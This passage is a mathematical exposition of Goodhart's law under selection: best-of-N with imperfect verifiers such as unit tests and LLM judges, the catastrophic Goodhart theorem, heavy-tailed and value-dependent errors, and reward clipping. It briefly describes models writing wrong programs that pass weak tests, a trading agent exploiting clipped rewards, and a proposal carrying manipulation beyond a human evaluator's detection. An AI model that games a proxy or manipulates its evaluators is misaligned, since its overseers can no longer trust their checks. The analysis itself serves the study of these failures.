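Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured such ceilings on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. They used the original unit tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to judge correctness. For a task that asked for only the positive numbers in a list, a model wrote a program that also cut off the decimals. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

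The weaker models had lower ceilings. Even with unlimited attempts, several couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. Poor tests for some tasks account for much of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in one analysis, over 10% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

The ceiling on accuracy depends on task difficulty, as a simplified model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B shows. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. Every correct program passes the tests, and so do a quarter of the wrong ones. The ceiling is therefore 96% for easy tasks, 37% for hard tasks and 72% overall.

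The same figures imply that about 16% of programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third. Tasks still unsolved after two attempts are mostly hard ones, and on those a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where human experts found more false passes among answers that had taken more attempts.

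This matters when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, then under the fitted model it is best to stop after two attempts. In experiments where the penalty was four times the reward, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. Selection through a pass/fail check therefore "does no harm" only if the user would have had to accept some answer anyway, or loses nothing from a wrong one.

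Even a small rate of checking errors can make the chosen answer much less likely to be correct. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) took 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems and flipped some of a perfect checker's verdicts. The chosen answer was correct 77% of the time with no flips, 53% with 10% flipped, and 29% with 30% flipped. With 50% flipped, it was correct 21% of the time, the same as a random answer. If all the problems had been equally hard, the formula would give about 70% at a flip rate of 10%. The actual 53% is lower, as expected when some problems are much harder than others.

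Stronger models also write wrong answers that are harder to catch. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Weak models still have lower ceilings because they write far more wrong programs. If Vicuna-7B were right 5% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, their ceilings would be 78% and 95%.

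Checking each answer several times helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar tested this with eight language models acting as judges. On competition mathematics problems, one randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised both figures slightly and left the average ceiling at about 72%, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. The majority vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge did, and the average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%.

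## Power-law error on ordinary values: gains from selection appear and then vanish

With power-law error, some selection improves the choice a great deal, but more selection removes the improvement. In the limit, the highest scorer is worth no more on average than an option picked at random.

Give the half-good, half-bad pool an error with tail

P(X > x) = (1 + x)^(−3) for x ≥ 0.

At any threshold t of 1 or more, good options pass with probability t^(−3) and bad ones with probability (1 + t)^(−3), so

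share of good options = 1 / (1 + (t/(1 + t))³).

| Threshold t | Good options above t | Options that score above t | Correlation of score and value above t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | all | 0.50 |
| 1 | 89% | 56% | −0.16 |
| 4 | 66% | 1 in 85 | −0.06 |
| 9 | 58% | 1 in 840 | −0.03 |
| 99 | 51% | 1 in 985,000 | −0.003 |

The mean error here is 0.5. An exponential error with the same mean would level off at 88%, so the two errors give almost the same result at t = 1. They differ only after that, when the gains from selection vanish under the power-law error but would persist under the exponential one.

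The extra unit of error that a bad option needs matters a lot at t = 1, because only one error in eight exceeds 1. It hardly matters at t = 99, because 97% of the errors that exceed 98 also exceed 99. A very high score is therefore about equally likely from either kind of option.

Best-of-N follows the same course:

| Draws (N) | Winner is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 16 | 78% |
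| 100 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 59% |
| 1,000,000 | 51% |

Picking the top-scoring option works best with five draws. A selector who knew the error distribution could do better by discarding every option that scores below 1 and picking at random from the rest, which gives a good option 89% of the time. Above 1, the chance that an option is good falls as its score rises, from 94% just above 1 to 71% at 4 and 60% at 9.

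A more accurate scorer postpones the decline but doesn't prevent it. If every error were ten times smaller, 99.9% of the options above t = 1 would be good, but the share would still fall to 58% among the roughly one in 870,000 options above t = 10. With the original errors, the share falls to 58% among the top 1 in 840, so dividing the errors by ten allows about a thousand times as many draws before the share falls that low.

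### The catastrophic Goodhart theorem

Values of 0 and 1 obviously can't compete with an error of 50. Values with no upper limit might seem able to, but Kwa and colleagues prove that they can't if their tail is thin enough. Let V and X be independent, and suppose that

- V has a finite mean,
- X is subexponential,
- t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞, for some p above 1.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V]. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

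The third condition requires the tail of the values to be thinner than the tail of the errors by somewhat more than a factor of t. Bounded values always meet this condition, and for them the theorem agrees with the general rule in the previous section. Normal and exponential values also meet it, whether the error is a power law or log-normal. If both tails are power laws, with the error's tail x^(−a) and the value's tail x^(−b), then b must be larger than a + 1.

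The proof compares each option's chance of passing with that of an option worth 0. Write

R(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

The mean value of the selected options is then E[V·R(V)] / E[R(V)]. If R were 1 everywhere, this would be the plain mean of the pool. R is close to 1 for values near zero but can be very large for values near t, so the proof requires showing that options with values near t are too rare to matter.

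It does this by using a function h(t) to divide the values into four regions. This function grows without limit, but slowly enough that P(X > t − h(t)) / P(X > t) tends to 1. For a power-law error, h(t) = √t works. Below, E[V; A] stands for the average of V when every option outside the set A counts as zero.

- **Very low values, v ≤ −h(t).** R lies between 0 and 1 here, so selection can change this region's contribution by at most E[|V|; V ≤ −h(t)]. That tends to zero because V has a finite mean.
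- **Ordinary values, between −h(t) and h(t).** Nearly all options are here. R is close to 1 across the whole region, so selection leaves the mix of values almost unchanged.
- **Middling values, from h(t) to t − h(t).** These options pass only if value and error are both fairly large. With a subexponential error, a large sum nearly always comes from one very large draw, so such combinations become negligible next to a single error above t.
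- **Very high values, v > t − h(t).** These options need little or no error, and R can be as large as 1/P(X > t). Their contribution is therefore at most E[V; V > t − h(t)] / P(X > t), which tends to zero by the third condition. The condition needs p above 1 because an option worth t adds t to the total.

The same division shows that E[R(V)] tends to 1, which completes the proof. (For middling values, Kwa and colleagues replace v by its upper bound t, and their next step then seems to lose a factor of t/h(t). Weighting each option by its actual value avoids the problem. The third condition keeps even this value-weighted tail thinner than the error's, so the theorem stands.)

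Suppose t is 100, values are standard normal and the error has tail x^(−3). One option in a million has an error above 100, while fewer than one in 10^1,700 has a value above 90. Almost every option that passes therefore has an ordinary value and a huge error.

In the simulations by Kwa and colleagues, the winner's true value improved steadily when errors were normal. With normal values and heavy-tailed errors, either log-normal or Student-t, it rose at first and then started to fall somewhere around N = 100 to 1,000. The correlation between score and value over the whole pool was about 0.89. With Lévy errors, which have a tail like x^(−1/2) and no finite mean, the winner was never clearly better than a random pick.

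### Among the top scorers, the ranking runs backwards

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a power-law error whose tail is (η/x)^a for x above a minimum error η. They assume a > 2 so that the error has finite variance. In the case they plot, a is 2.5 and the correlation over the whole pool is 0.99999, yet as selection gets stricter, the mean value of the selected options rises, peaks and then drops sharply back towards 0.5.

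For a = 3 there is a simple formula. At any threshold t of at least 1 + η,

E[V | U > t] = t / (2t − 1).

The size of the errors doesn't appear in it. Smaller errors make options above t rarer, but the ones that get there are no better. With a whole-pool correlation of 0.9, η is about 0.16 and the results are:

| Options kept | Mean true value |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 48% | 0.75 |
| Top 12% | 0.89 |
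| Top 1 in 630 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 270,000 | 0.52 |

The peak is at about the top 12%. Beyond it, keeping fewer options makes the selection worse.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang measure the decline by the correlation between score and value among the options kept. They prove that this correlation is negative when the fraction kept, α, is small enough, and that it shrinks towards zero in proportion to α^(1/a) as α falls further. As the errors become very small, the correlation at the threshold t = 1 + η tends to −1/(a − 1) if a is above 3, and to −√((a − 2)/(2(a − 1))) if a is between 2 and 3. Both limits approach −1/2 as a approaches 3, so a score that is almost perfectly correlated with value over the whole pool can have a correlation of about −0.5 with value among the options kept.

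The sign comes from a property of power laws. If an error is larger than x, it exceeds x by x/(a − 1) on average, so larger errors overshoot by more. An option of value v needs an error above t − v, and if it passes, its average score is

t + (t − v)/(a − 1).

Among options that score above a threshold, the average score falls as the true value v rises. Worse options need larger errors to pass, and with power-law errors, those that pass overshoot the threshold by more on average. In the half-good, half-bad pool, the bad options above any threshold of 1 or more score half a point higher on average than the good ones. With exponential errors, the average overshoot is the same for every option, so value and score are uncorrelated among the options that pass. With normal errors, the average overshoot shrinks as the required error grows, and better options have higher average scores.

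El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the power-law case a strong Goodhart's law because further selection harms the goal rather than just failing to help. The choice is worse than it would be under gentler selection, but independent errors can't make it worse than a random one.

They also offer a rule of thumb for how hard to select. If the correlation over the whole pool is ρ, it can be counterproductive to keep a fraction smaller than

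α = √(ρ^(−2) − 1).

The formula gives 48% for a correlation of 0.9 (the paper prints 49%) and 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These alarming figures depend on strong assumptions. The rule is meant for errors that are independent of value and have thick tails, particularly power-law tails, and it sets α equal to the noise ratio ε without working out the constant between them. It is too cautious in the table above, where stopping at 48% gives a mean value of 0.75 when 0.89 was available. It also doesn't apply to normal errors, where selecting harder never does harm, and a selector can't tell from the correlation over the whole pool which kind of error is present.

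Log-normal error is harder to analyse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed one case numerically and found that the mean value rose, fell and then rose again to a new high, but they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, the mean must eventually return to the pool average, because the general rule for bounded values also covers log-normal error.

### How far off the downturn can be

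When values are bounded and the error is a power law, the gain from selection must eventually decline as the number of options N grows, but the decline may come too late to matter. At a high score s, an option's expected value exceeds the pool mean by about (a + 1)·Var(V)/s. The highest score among N options grows like N^(1/a), so the advantage shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/a).

Gui and colleagues tested this with Student-t errors. The Student-t distribution is bell-shaped with a power-law tail like x^(−ν), where ν is its number of degrees of freedom, and it approaches a normal distribution as ν grows. They combined each error distribution with uniform values at six whole-pool correlations, and measured best-of-N up to N = 512 on 20,000 sets of candidates per combination.

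| ν | N^(−1/ν) at N = 512 | N needed to bring it to 0.1 | Result up to N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.08 | about 300 | decline at all six correlations |
| 6 | 0.35 | 1 million | decline at all six correlations |
| 10 | 0.54 | 10 billion | borderline |
| 30 | 0.81 | 10^30 | no decline |

A higher correlation delayed and reduced the decline but didn't prevent it for the heavier tails. With ν = 30, no one will ever draw enough options for the return to the mean to matter in practice, though that error is technically heavy-tailed, like the one with ν = 2.5. We can therefore infer little about a particular search from knowing that its error is heavy-tailed, unless we also have some idea of the exponent and how large the errors are.

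The opposite mistake is to assume that a rising curve will keep rising. Suppose the half-good, half-bad pool has standard normal errors, except that one error in a million is drawn from the tail (1 + x)^(−3). One option in 63,000 scores above t = 5, and 99% of those options are good. One in 340 million scores above t = 7, and only 67% of those are good. A test on 10,000 options would almost certainly look like a test of plain normal error. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if two scorers differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, their best-of-N results differ by at most N·δ times the range of the values. No finite pool can therefore rule out a decline at values of N larger than the pool.

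They also prove that if expected value rises with the score to a single peak and then falls, the expected value of best-of-N also has a single peak as N grows. The selector can then stop at the first N where another draw no longer helps, because no larger N will do better. The running example meets this condition, and its best-of-N value peaks at five draws. An error made up of several components, like the glitchy normal error, may not meet it.

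### Heavy tails in a finite world

Strictly speaking, a finite set of options can't have heavy-tailed errors, because the errors have a maximum. A language model with a limited context window can only read or write finitely many texts, so the errors in scoring them are bounded. Kwa and colleagues therefore call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

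This is a reasonable definition, since a bound on the error helps only at the very highest scores. Suppose errors in the running example never exceed 99. Bad options then can't score above 99, so every option that does is good. But only one option in 65 million scores that high. The share of good options first falls from 89% to about 52% and stays near there over most of the range before recovering. A search through a million options would almost certainly end in the range where the share is near 52%.

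### An older result about outliers

Statisticians worked out the essential mathematics decades earlier, while studying how much someone should revise a prior belief about an unknown quantity after a single observation very far from what they expected.

If the prior and the measurement error are both normal, the belief moves in proportion to the gap between the observation and the prior mean, however large that gap is. If the error has a much heavier tail than the prior, the belief at first moves towards the observation, but it returns to where it started as the observation becomes more extreme. For example, a record sheet showing that a player scored 30 points in one trial game would raise the scout's opinion of the player. A figure of 300 would almost certainly be a recording error, so the scout would ignore it and assume that the player is about average.

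Bruno de Finetti described this rejection of outliers in 1961. Philip Dawid, in *Posterior expectations for large observations* (1973), and Anthony O'Hagan (1979) then gave sufficient conditions for it, according to Andrade and O'Hagan (2006) in *Bayesian robustness modelling of scale and location parameters using regularly varying distributions*. Here V is the unknown quantity, the distribution of values in the pool is the prior, and U is the observation. Rejecting the outlier means that E[V | U = u] returns to E[V] as u grows. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues is the version for all scores above a threshold.

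If the prior has the heavier tail instead, the estimate follows the observation when the two conflict. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) describes a general pattern in which heavy-tailed models usually resolve a conflict in favour of the sources with the lightest tails.

Statisticians choose heavy-tailed models because these models discount extreme observations. They usually have many observations, so ignoring an extreme one protects the conclusions they draw from the rest. But someone who picks the top scorer has selected the observation that a statistician would throw away. Once that score is discounted, nothing distinguishes the option from any other.

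We can't tell from the older literature how real scorers behave, though. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O’Hagan and Pericchi review proofs for cases ranging from a single observation to models with many parameters, and conclude that these results fall far short of covering models as complex as those in routine use.

### Is an average result a catastrophe?

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa first presented the theorem in a 2023 essay, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* One reader objected to the title, arguing that a catastrophe should be much worse than average, while the theorem only shows that selection ends up back at the average. An AI company might even find the result encouraging, since it seems to imply that optimising too hard wastes some effort but does no damage.

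The reply was that "catastrophic" alludes to "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network entirely losing its skill at one task when it learns another. Such a network performs no worse than chance at the forgotten task, and the term doesn't imply a real-world disaster. The theorem also couldn't have produced a result worse than average, because it assumes independent error. Earlier work had already covered cases in which pursuing one goal damages another, and Thomas and Kwa wanted to know whether selection could fail without such a conflict.

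They also questioned whether an average result is safe. If the pool consists of everything a language model might write before being trained to behave well, an average result means selection has added no safety. For a system that can act on a large scale, a randomly chosen outcome might itself be a disaster.

The objection is right that the word misleads people who don't know the machine-learning term. It is less convincing as reassurance, partly because it omits the gains lost by selecting from too many draws. In the running example, the top-scoring draw out of five is good 83% of the time. With a million draws, 200,000 times as many, that falls to 51%.

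## When true value is heavy-tailed too

If true value and error both have heavy tails, an option with an extreme score is almost always either excellent or badly overrated, rather than moderately good and moderately overrated. Hard selection can then give good results on average even when nearly every option it picks is a mistake.

### A single big jump

When a sum of heavy-tailed draws is very large, it is usually because one draw is very large, which probabilists call the principle of a single big jump. If value and error are independent and both have the tail (1 + x)^(−3), then among options that score 100, a value of 0 with an error of 100 is about 440,000 times as likely as a value of 50 with an error of 50. Value and error both exceed 10 in only about one in 670 of these options.

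If value and error share a heavy-tailed distribution, then by symmetry an option that scores 100 is worth exactly 50 on average, as it would be if they shared a normal or exponential distribution. With heavy tails, though, about half of these options are worth nearly 100, the other half are ordinary, and almost none are worth close to 50.

### The odds that a winner is real

Call a winner real if its score comes mostly from its true value. Since we can ignore the cases in which value and error are both large,

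P(U > t) ≈ P(V > t) + P(X > t),

and the odds that an option scoring above t is real are P(V > t) / P(X > t), the ratio of the two tails.

Suppose values have the tail t^(−3) and errors have the same distribution at half the scale. The tail of the errors is then (2t)^(−3), or one eighth of t^(−3). An extreme score is therefore 8 times as likely to come from a high value as from a large error, so about 89% of extreme winners have a high value. If the scales are equal, half of them do. Harder selection doesn't change these shares, but the winner's expected value keeps growing in proportion to its score.

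| Scale of errors relative to values | Real winners, exponent 2 | Real winners, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 99% | 99.9% |
| Half | 80% | 89% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 20% | 11% |

In a comment on *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023), an essay about noisy medical trials, Fabien Roger describes simulations that fit this pattern. He concludes that if noise is smaller than the real differences, even by a factor of 2, you can probably trust the top results whatever the shape of the distributions. This rule is reasonable when the two tails fall at the same rate, though one extreme winner in five can still be false. It can fail if the error has the heavier tail. Suppose errors have a tenth of the scale of values, but the error tail has exponent 2 and the value tail has exponent 3. The odds that a winner with score t is real are then 100/t to 1, so most winners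 are real up to a score of 100 and most are false beyond it. About one option in 500,000 scores above 100.

### When the exponents differ

Suppose a value exceeds t with probability t^(−a) and an error exceeds t with probability t^(−b), both for t above 1. A smaller a or b means a heavier tail. The odds that a score above t comes from a high value rather than a large error are about t^(b−a). As t increases, these odds grow without limit if a is below b and shrink to zero if a is above b.

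The share of real winners doesn't settle what the winners are worth on average, because real winners can be enormous. For a power law, the mean of the values above t is a·t/(a − 1). If a is above b, nearly all winners are ordinary options with huge errors, and a share of about t^(b−a) are real. Adding the two groups gives

E[V | U > t] ≈ E[V] + t^(b−a) · a·t/(a − 1) = E[V] + (a/(a − 1)) · t^(1−(a−b)).

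The last term grows with t if the gap a − b is less than 1 and shrinks to zero if the gap is more than 1. If the gap is exactly 1, expected value converges to a fixed level above the pool mean. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore requires a gap of more than 1, which agrees with the theorem for lighter-tailed value.

The table shows one case on each side of these boundaries, with an error exponent of 1.5 throughout.

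| Value exponent | Mean of the pool | Mean above t = 10 | Mean above t = 100 | Mean above t = 10,000 | Real winners above t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5 | 26 | 370 | 45,000 | 91% |
| 2 | 2 | 5.7 | 20 | 200 | 1% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.0001% |

With a value exponent of 2, a selector who accepts only scores above 10,000 gets an ordinary option 99 times out of 100. The remaining one is worth 20,000 on average, which brings the overall mean to about 200. Whether this is a good result depends on how many choices the selector makes. A fund that can back several hundred options scoring this high will probably do very well, while someone who picks once will almost certainly get an ordinary one.

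We can find how overrated the winners are by swapping value and error in the same calculation. If b is above a + 1, the average error among winners returns to its average in the whole pool, so even the most extreme scores are hardly inflated. If b lies between a and a + 1, nearly every winner has a high true value, but the average error still grows because the few that won through error are so badly overrated. With a value exponent of 1.25, winners scoring above 10,000 have an average error of about 2,700, compared with 3 for a random option.

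### A sign error in a published theorem

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also study power-law value with power-law error, but they track the correlation between score and value among the options kept. They find that as selection gets harder, this correlation tends to 1 if value has the heavier tail. If error has the heavier tail, then according to their theorem the correlation is negative under very hard selection and shrinks towards zero.

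By their own formula, however, C isn't always positive. Apart from a positive factor, it equals

b/(b − 1) − (a − 1)/(a − 2).

The first fraction is 1 + 1/(b − 1) and the second is 1 + 1/(a − 2), so C is positive only if a − 2 > b − 1, which means the gap a − b is more than 1. With b = 3, the first fraction minus the second is 0.1 at a = 4.5 and about −0.17 at a = 3.5. The published proof checks the sign only for gaps above 1. For gaps between 0 and 1, the theorem gives the wrong sign, and the correlation is positive as it shrinks.

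Two effects push the correlation in opposite directions. False winners score higher on average than real ones because the error has the heavier tail, which lowers the correlation. Among real winners, a higher score means a higher value, which raises it. The upward effect is stronger if the gap is below 1. The paper's appendix also derives the expected value of the selected options, and the results match those above. The expected value grows for gaps between 0 and 1 and returns to the pool mean for larger gaps.

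Even with a large gap between the exponents, the harm may not start until selection is extreme. In the case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the exponents are 6 for value and 2.5 for error, and the correlation across the whole pool is about 0.99999. The strong Goodhart effect appears only when selection reaches about one option in four million.

### Where value may be heavy-tailed

People often say that a few papers account for most of the progress in a field, a few start-ups for most of a venture fund's profits, and a few charities for most of the good that a given budget can do. If they are right, true value in these pools is heavy-tailed. This is hard to confirm for papers and charities, because citation counts and cost-effectiveness estimates are themselves scores, and a long tail in them could come from their errors. Venture returns are better evidence, because they measure the money that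 investors are trying to make.

Jan Christian Refsgaard, another commenter on Neyman's essay, reports that a Cauchy distribution fits more than 20,000 treatment effects from the Cochrane database of medical trials very well, once each effect is divided by its standard error and noise is accounted for. The Cauchy is bell-shaped, but its tail falls like x^(−1), which is so heavy that the distribution has no mean. If the remaining noise is normal, a result 10 standard errors from zero should shrink by only about 0.2 standard errors, while small results should shrink a lot. But a very large trial of a modest treatment also produces an effect many standard errors from zero, so part of this tail may reflect differences in the size of trials.

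Neyman's essay starts with a case where true value is light-tailed. He imagines a government programme that tests 2,000 health interventions, whose true quality is normal with standard deviation 1. Each trial has normal noise of unknown size, and Neyman gives the noise's standard deviation a log-normal distribution that lies mostly between 1 and 3. The expected quality of an intervention then rises with its measured result up to about 2.8, where it reaches 0.57, and falls after that. No result, however good, could convince him that an intervention belongs in the top quarter. Mixing normal errors of very different sizes produces a heavy-tailed error, so expected quality follows the power-law pattern, in which gains appear and then vanish.

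Neyman leaves open what happens if quality is heavy-tailed too. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, believe it is. The tail ratio answers this for the most extreme results. The error in Neyman's model has a heavy tail, but one lighter than any power law. If quality follows a power law, the very highest results therefore come almost entirely from real quality, although expected quality may still fall as scores rise over some lower range.

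A reader of *How much do you believe your results* on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the noise would hardly matter. If the best intervention is 10 standard deviations better than the mean, a normally distributed error can't change its estimate much, and the central limit theorem implies that experimental noise is normal. Neyman replied that the noise's heavy tail comes from not knowing how noisy each trial is, and that a power law might also be a reasonable model of that uncertainty. The reader answered that the best interventions may be orders of magnitude better than the average one, but that there is no reason to think the noisiest trials are orders of magnitude noisier.

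The central limit theorem makes sampling noise close to normal in a large, well-run trial, but it doesn't cover mistakes in the trial's design or in its stated uncertainty. Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. Differences between measurements of the same quantity, divided by their stated uncertainties, fitted heavy-tailed Student-t distributions that were often almost Cauchy. Disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as common as a normal distribution would predict. If an error really has a tail exponent of 1, as in a Cauchy distribution, the expected value of the selected options keeps growing as selection gets harder only if value has a tail exponent below 2. But when the stated uncertainties are small compared with the differences in value, the errors may dominate only at scores higher than anyone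 will ever see.

### Can anyone predict the outcome?

Another reader asked about the catastrophic Goodhart theorem, wanting to know what happens to expected true value if true value and error both have heavy tails. The researchers replied that if the two are independent, then as the score threshold rises, the average of the lighter-tailed one returns to its original mean and the average of the other grows without limit, unless the tails are very similar. They said that without independence, almost anything could happen. The reader concluded that we can predict effectively nothing about real cases of Goodhart's law.

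This is too pessimistic for independent error. The exponents and scales determine the outcome, and for power laws "very similar" means exponents less than 1 apart. It is harder to find out which tail belongs to which quantity. The tail of the score is roughly the sum of the two tails, so its exponent is the smaller of a and b. Scores with exponent 2 therefore look much the same in the tail whether that exponent comes from the values or the errors.

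The reply included a guess that error usually has the heavier tail, since Goodhart's law is so common and most measures keep working only because people notice and fix their failures. This is indirect evidence at best, because measures can also fail for reasons other than heavy tails.

A few top scorers could be given a second, independent test. If errors have the tail (1 + x)^(−3), an ordinary option that scored 100 by luck has about one chance in 130,000 of getting another error above 50, while an excellent option would score near 100 again. The second test would therefore separate the excellent options from the overrated ones almost perfectly, and show which are more common, unless it repeats the mistakes of the first.

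### Clipping the score

Another possible remedy is to clip the score by replacing every score above some cap with the cap itself. In best-of-N, all options above the cap then tie, and the selector picks one of them at random. Raising N further no longer makes selection stricter.

A cap helps if the gap between the exponents is more than 1. In the earlier table, with a value exponent of 3, a cap at 10 keeps the winner's expected value at about 2.1 instead of letting it fall back to 1.5. With a value exponent of 2, the same cap keeps it at 5.7, whereas a threshold of 10,000 would have given 200. Someone who doesn't know the exponents can't tell whether a cap will preserve the winner's expected value or lose most of it.

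Rescaling rewards without changing their ranking doesn't affect best-of-N, but it does affect an agent trained to maximise average reward, because the agent has to trade large rewards against small ones. Kwa and colleagues note that rescaling can avoid catastrophic Goodhart by turning a heavy-tailed reward into a light-tailed one, but that it can also cause unintended behaviour if the true reward is heavy-tailed. Their example is a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and clipping the agent's rewards removes its incentive to distinguish huge gains or losses from even larger ones.

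Suppose a trading strategy earns $100 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses $1 million on the remaining day. It loses about $900 a day on average. If the training process clips each day's reward to between −$1,000 and $1,000, the same strategy appears to earn about $99 a day.

Clipping is less of a problem when the reward was already only a stand-in. Researchers who train agents on Atari games clip each change in score to between −1 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues cite this as a case where changing the reward need not do harm.

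## When error depends on true value

The theorems on normal, exponential and power-law error assume that error is independent of true value. Several readers of Thomas and Kwa's 2023 essay on catastrophic Goodhart thought this was its least plausible assumption. One, leogao, expected catastrophic Goodhart to come from error that depends on value much more often than from independent error with a heavy tail. Another worried about extremal Goodhart. An expert can usually judge a research proposal fairly well, but if the proposal contains manipulation cleverer than any a human could write, the expert's error won't look like random noise.

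Thomas and Kwa agreed that independence is a strong assumption and gave a reason to doubt it: complicated plans tend to have larger effects, good or bad, and are harder to evaluate, so both value and error vary more among them. They kept the assumption partly because they couldn't think of a simple form of dependence. They also expected similar results to hold if they relaxed independence substantially.

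Hard selection can pick the best options in the pool or the worst, depending on how the model's error changes with an option's true value.

### Correlated normal error

In the simplest case, value and error are both normal but correlated. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, and let both means be zero. Then

E[V | U = u] = u · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

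The derivation is the same as for independent normals, except that the covariance of value and score is now a + c and the variance of the score is a + b + 2c. The variance is positive, so the slope has the same sign as a + c. Selection does harm if c is below −a, because each extra unit of value then lowers the error by more than one unit on average, and better options get lower scores.

With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25. An option that scores 4 is worth −1 on average, and the best of 100 draws is worth about −0.9. The problem is noticeable even without a large search. Score and value correlate at −0.35 across the whole pool, and the higher-scoring of two random options is the better one only 38% of the time. The slope is the same at ordinary scores as at extreme ones, so correlated normal error can't produce a score that works under weak selection but fails under strong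 selection.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that expected value grows without limit in this model if a is larger than b. This condition rules out the harmful case, because the covariance c is at most √(ab) in size and so can't reach −a. It is stricter than necessary, since the proof only needs a + c to be positive. They also show that the correlation between score and value among the top scorers tends to zero unless value and error are perfectly correlated. They call this "benign" Goodhart because the value of the selected options still keeps rising, as it does when the error is independent.

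They add that negative covariance raises the expected value of the selected options. That holds only if a is larger than b and we compare options at the same score. With a = 4 and b = 1, changing c from 0 to −1.5 raises the slope from 0.8 to 1.25, so the expected value at a score of 4 rises from 3.2 to 5. But high scores also become rarer, and the expected value of the top-scoring of 100 draws falls slightly, from 4.5 to 4.4.

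### Unequal spread

A problem is much harder to notice when the average error is zero at every true value and only the spread changes. Suppose that errors in the half-good, half-bad pool are normal, with standard deviation 1 for good options and 2 for worthless ones.

| Threshold t | Good options above t | Options that score above t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 67% |
| 1 | 62% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 16% |
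| 4 | 6% | 1 in 83 |
| 6 | 0.02% | 1 in 1,500 |

To reach a threshold of t = 2, a good option needs an error of at least 1 and a worthless option needs an error of at least 2. Each is one standard deviation above zero for that kind of option, so the two kinds pass equally often. At higher thresholds worthless options pass more often, and selection does worse than a random pick, which is impossible when error is independent of true value. The top-scoring of two draws is good 59% of the time, and the top-scoring of 100 only 11%.

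The odds that an option with score s is good are

2 · exp(s − 1/2 − 3s²/8) to 1.

The term s favours good options because they start one point ahead. The term −3s²/8 comes from the wider error of the worthless ones. The chance that an option is good peaks at 70%, at a score of about 1.3. Above that score, the squared term grows faster than s, so a higher score makes the option less likely to be good.

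If we swap the two spreads, good options make up 76% of those scoring above t = 1, 93% above t = 2 and 99.95% above t = 4. Dependence between error and value can therefore hurt or help, depending on which options have more variable scores.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that values lie in a fixed range, that the error at value v is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v), and that σ varies continuously and is largest at a single value v* that occurs in the pool. Then

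E[V | U = s] → v* as s → ∞,

and the expected value of the best-of-N winner also tends to v* as N grows. If v* is below the pool mean, very hard selection is worse than picking at random. The reason is visible in the logarithm of the error's density, which apart from smaller terms is

−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)².

The spread affects the s² term, while v itself first appears in the s term, so for large enough s, a difference in spread outweighs any difference in value.

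They also simulated this with values spread evenly around a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Errors were about 7.4 times as spread out for the worst options as for the best. With a correlation of 0.5 between score and value over the whole pool, the winner's value peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 1.94 at N = 512. No option in the pool is worth more than 1.73, so by then the winner was worse than a random pick. With a correlation of 0.8, the winner's value peaked at N = 32 and then fell by 0.60, although the scorer's rank accuracy was 83%. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, it did not decline up to N = 512. When the best options had the widest errors instead, the winner's value was highest at N = 512 for all six correlations tested.

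Proportional errors are a common source of unequal spread. An analyst who misjudges every project's profit by a random percentage makes the largest errors on the projects with the largest gains and losses. If the worst project could lose more than the best could earn, and the percentage error is normally distributed, selecting very hard for estimated profit ends up choosing the worst project. This requires errors of more than 100%, because a smaller error can't make a loss look like a gain. If the largest possible loss and gain are equal, the errors on those two projects have the same spread, and selection ends up choosing the best project because it needs a smaller error to reach the same score.

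The shape of the tail matters even more than the spread. Gui and colleagues show that if options are either correct or incorrect, an extreme score is more likely to come from the group with the heavier tail. If the tails have the same shape, it is more likely to come from the group with the wider spread. The higher starting score of correct options matters only if the spreads are also equal.

### Why an unbiased score is not enough

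The spread of the errors can cause each of these failures even when the score is unbiased at every level of value. Thomas and Kwa ask readers to construct such a case as an exercise. In the comments, Kwa later gave an example that shows how fragile the results for normal error are.

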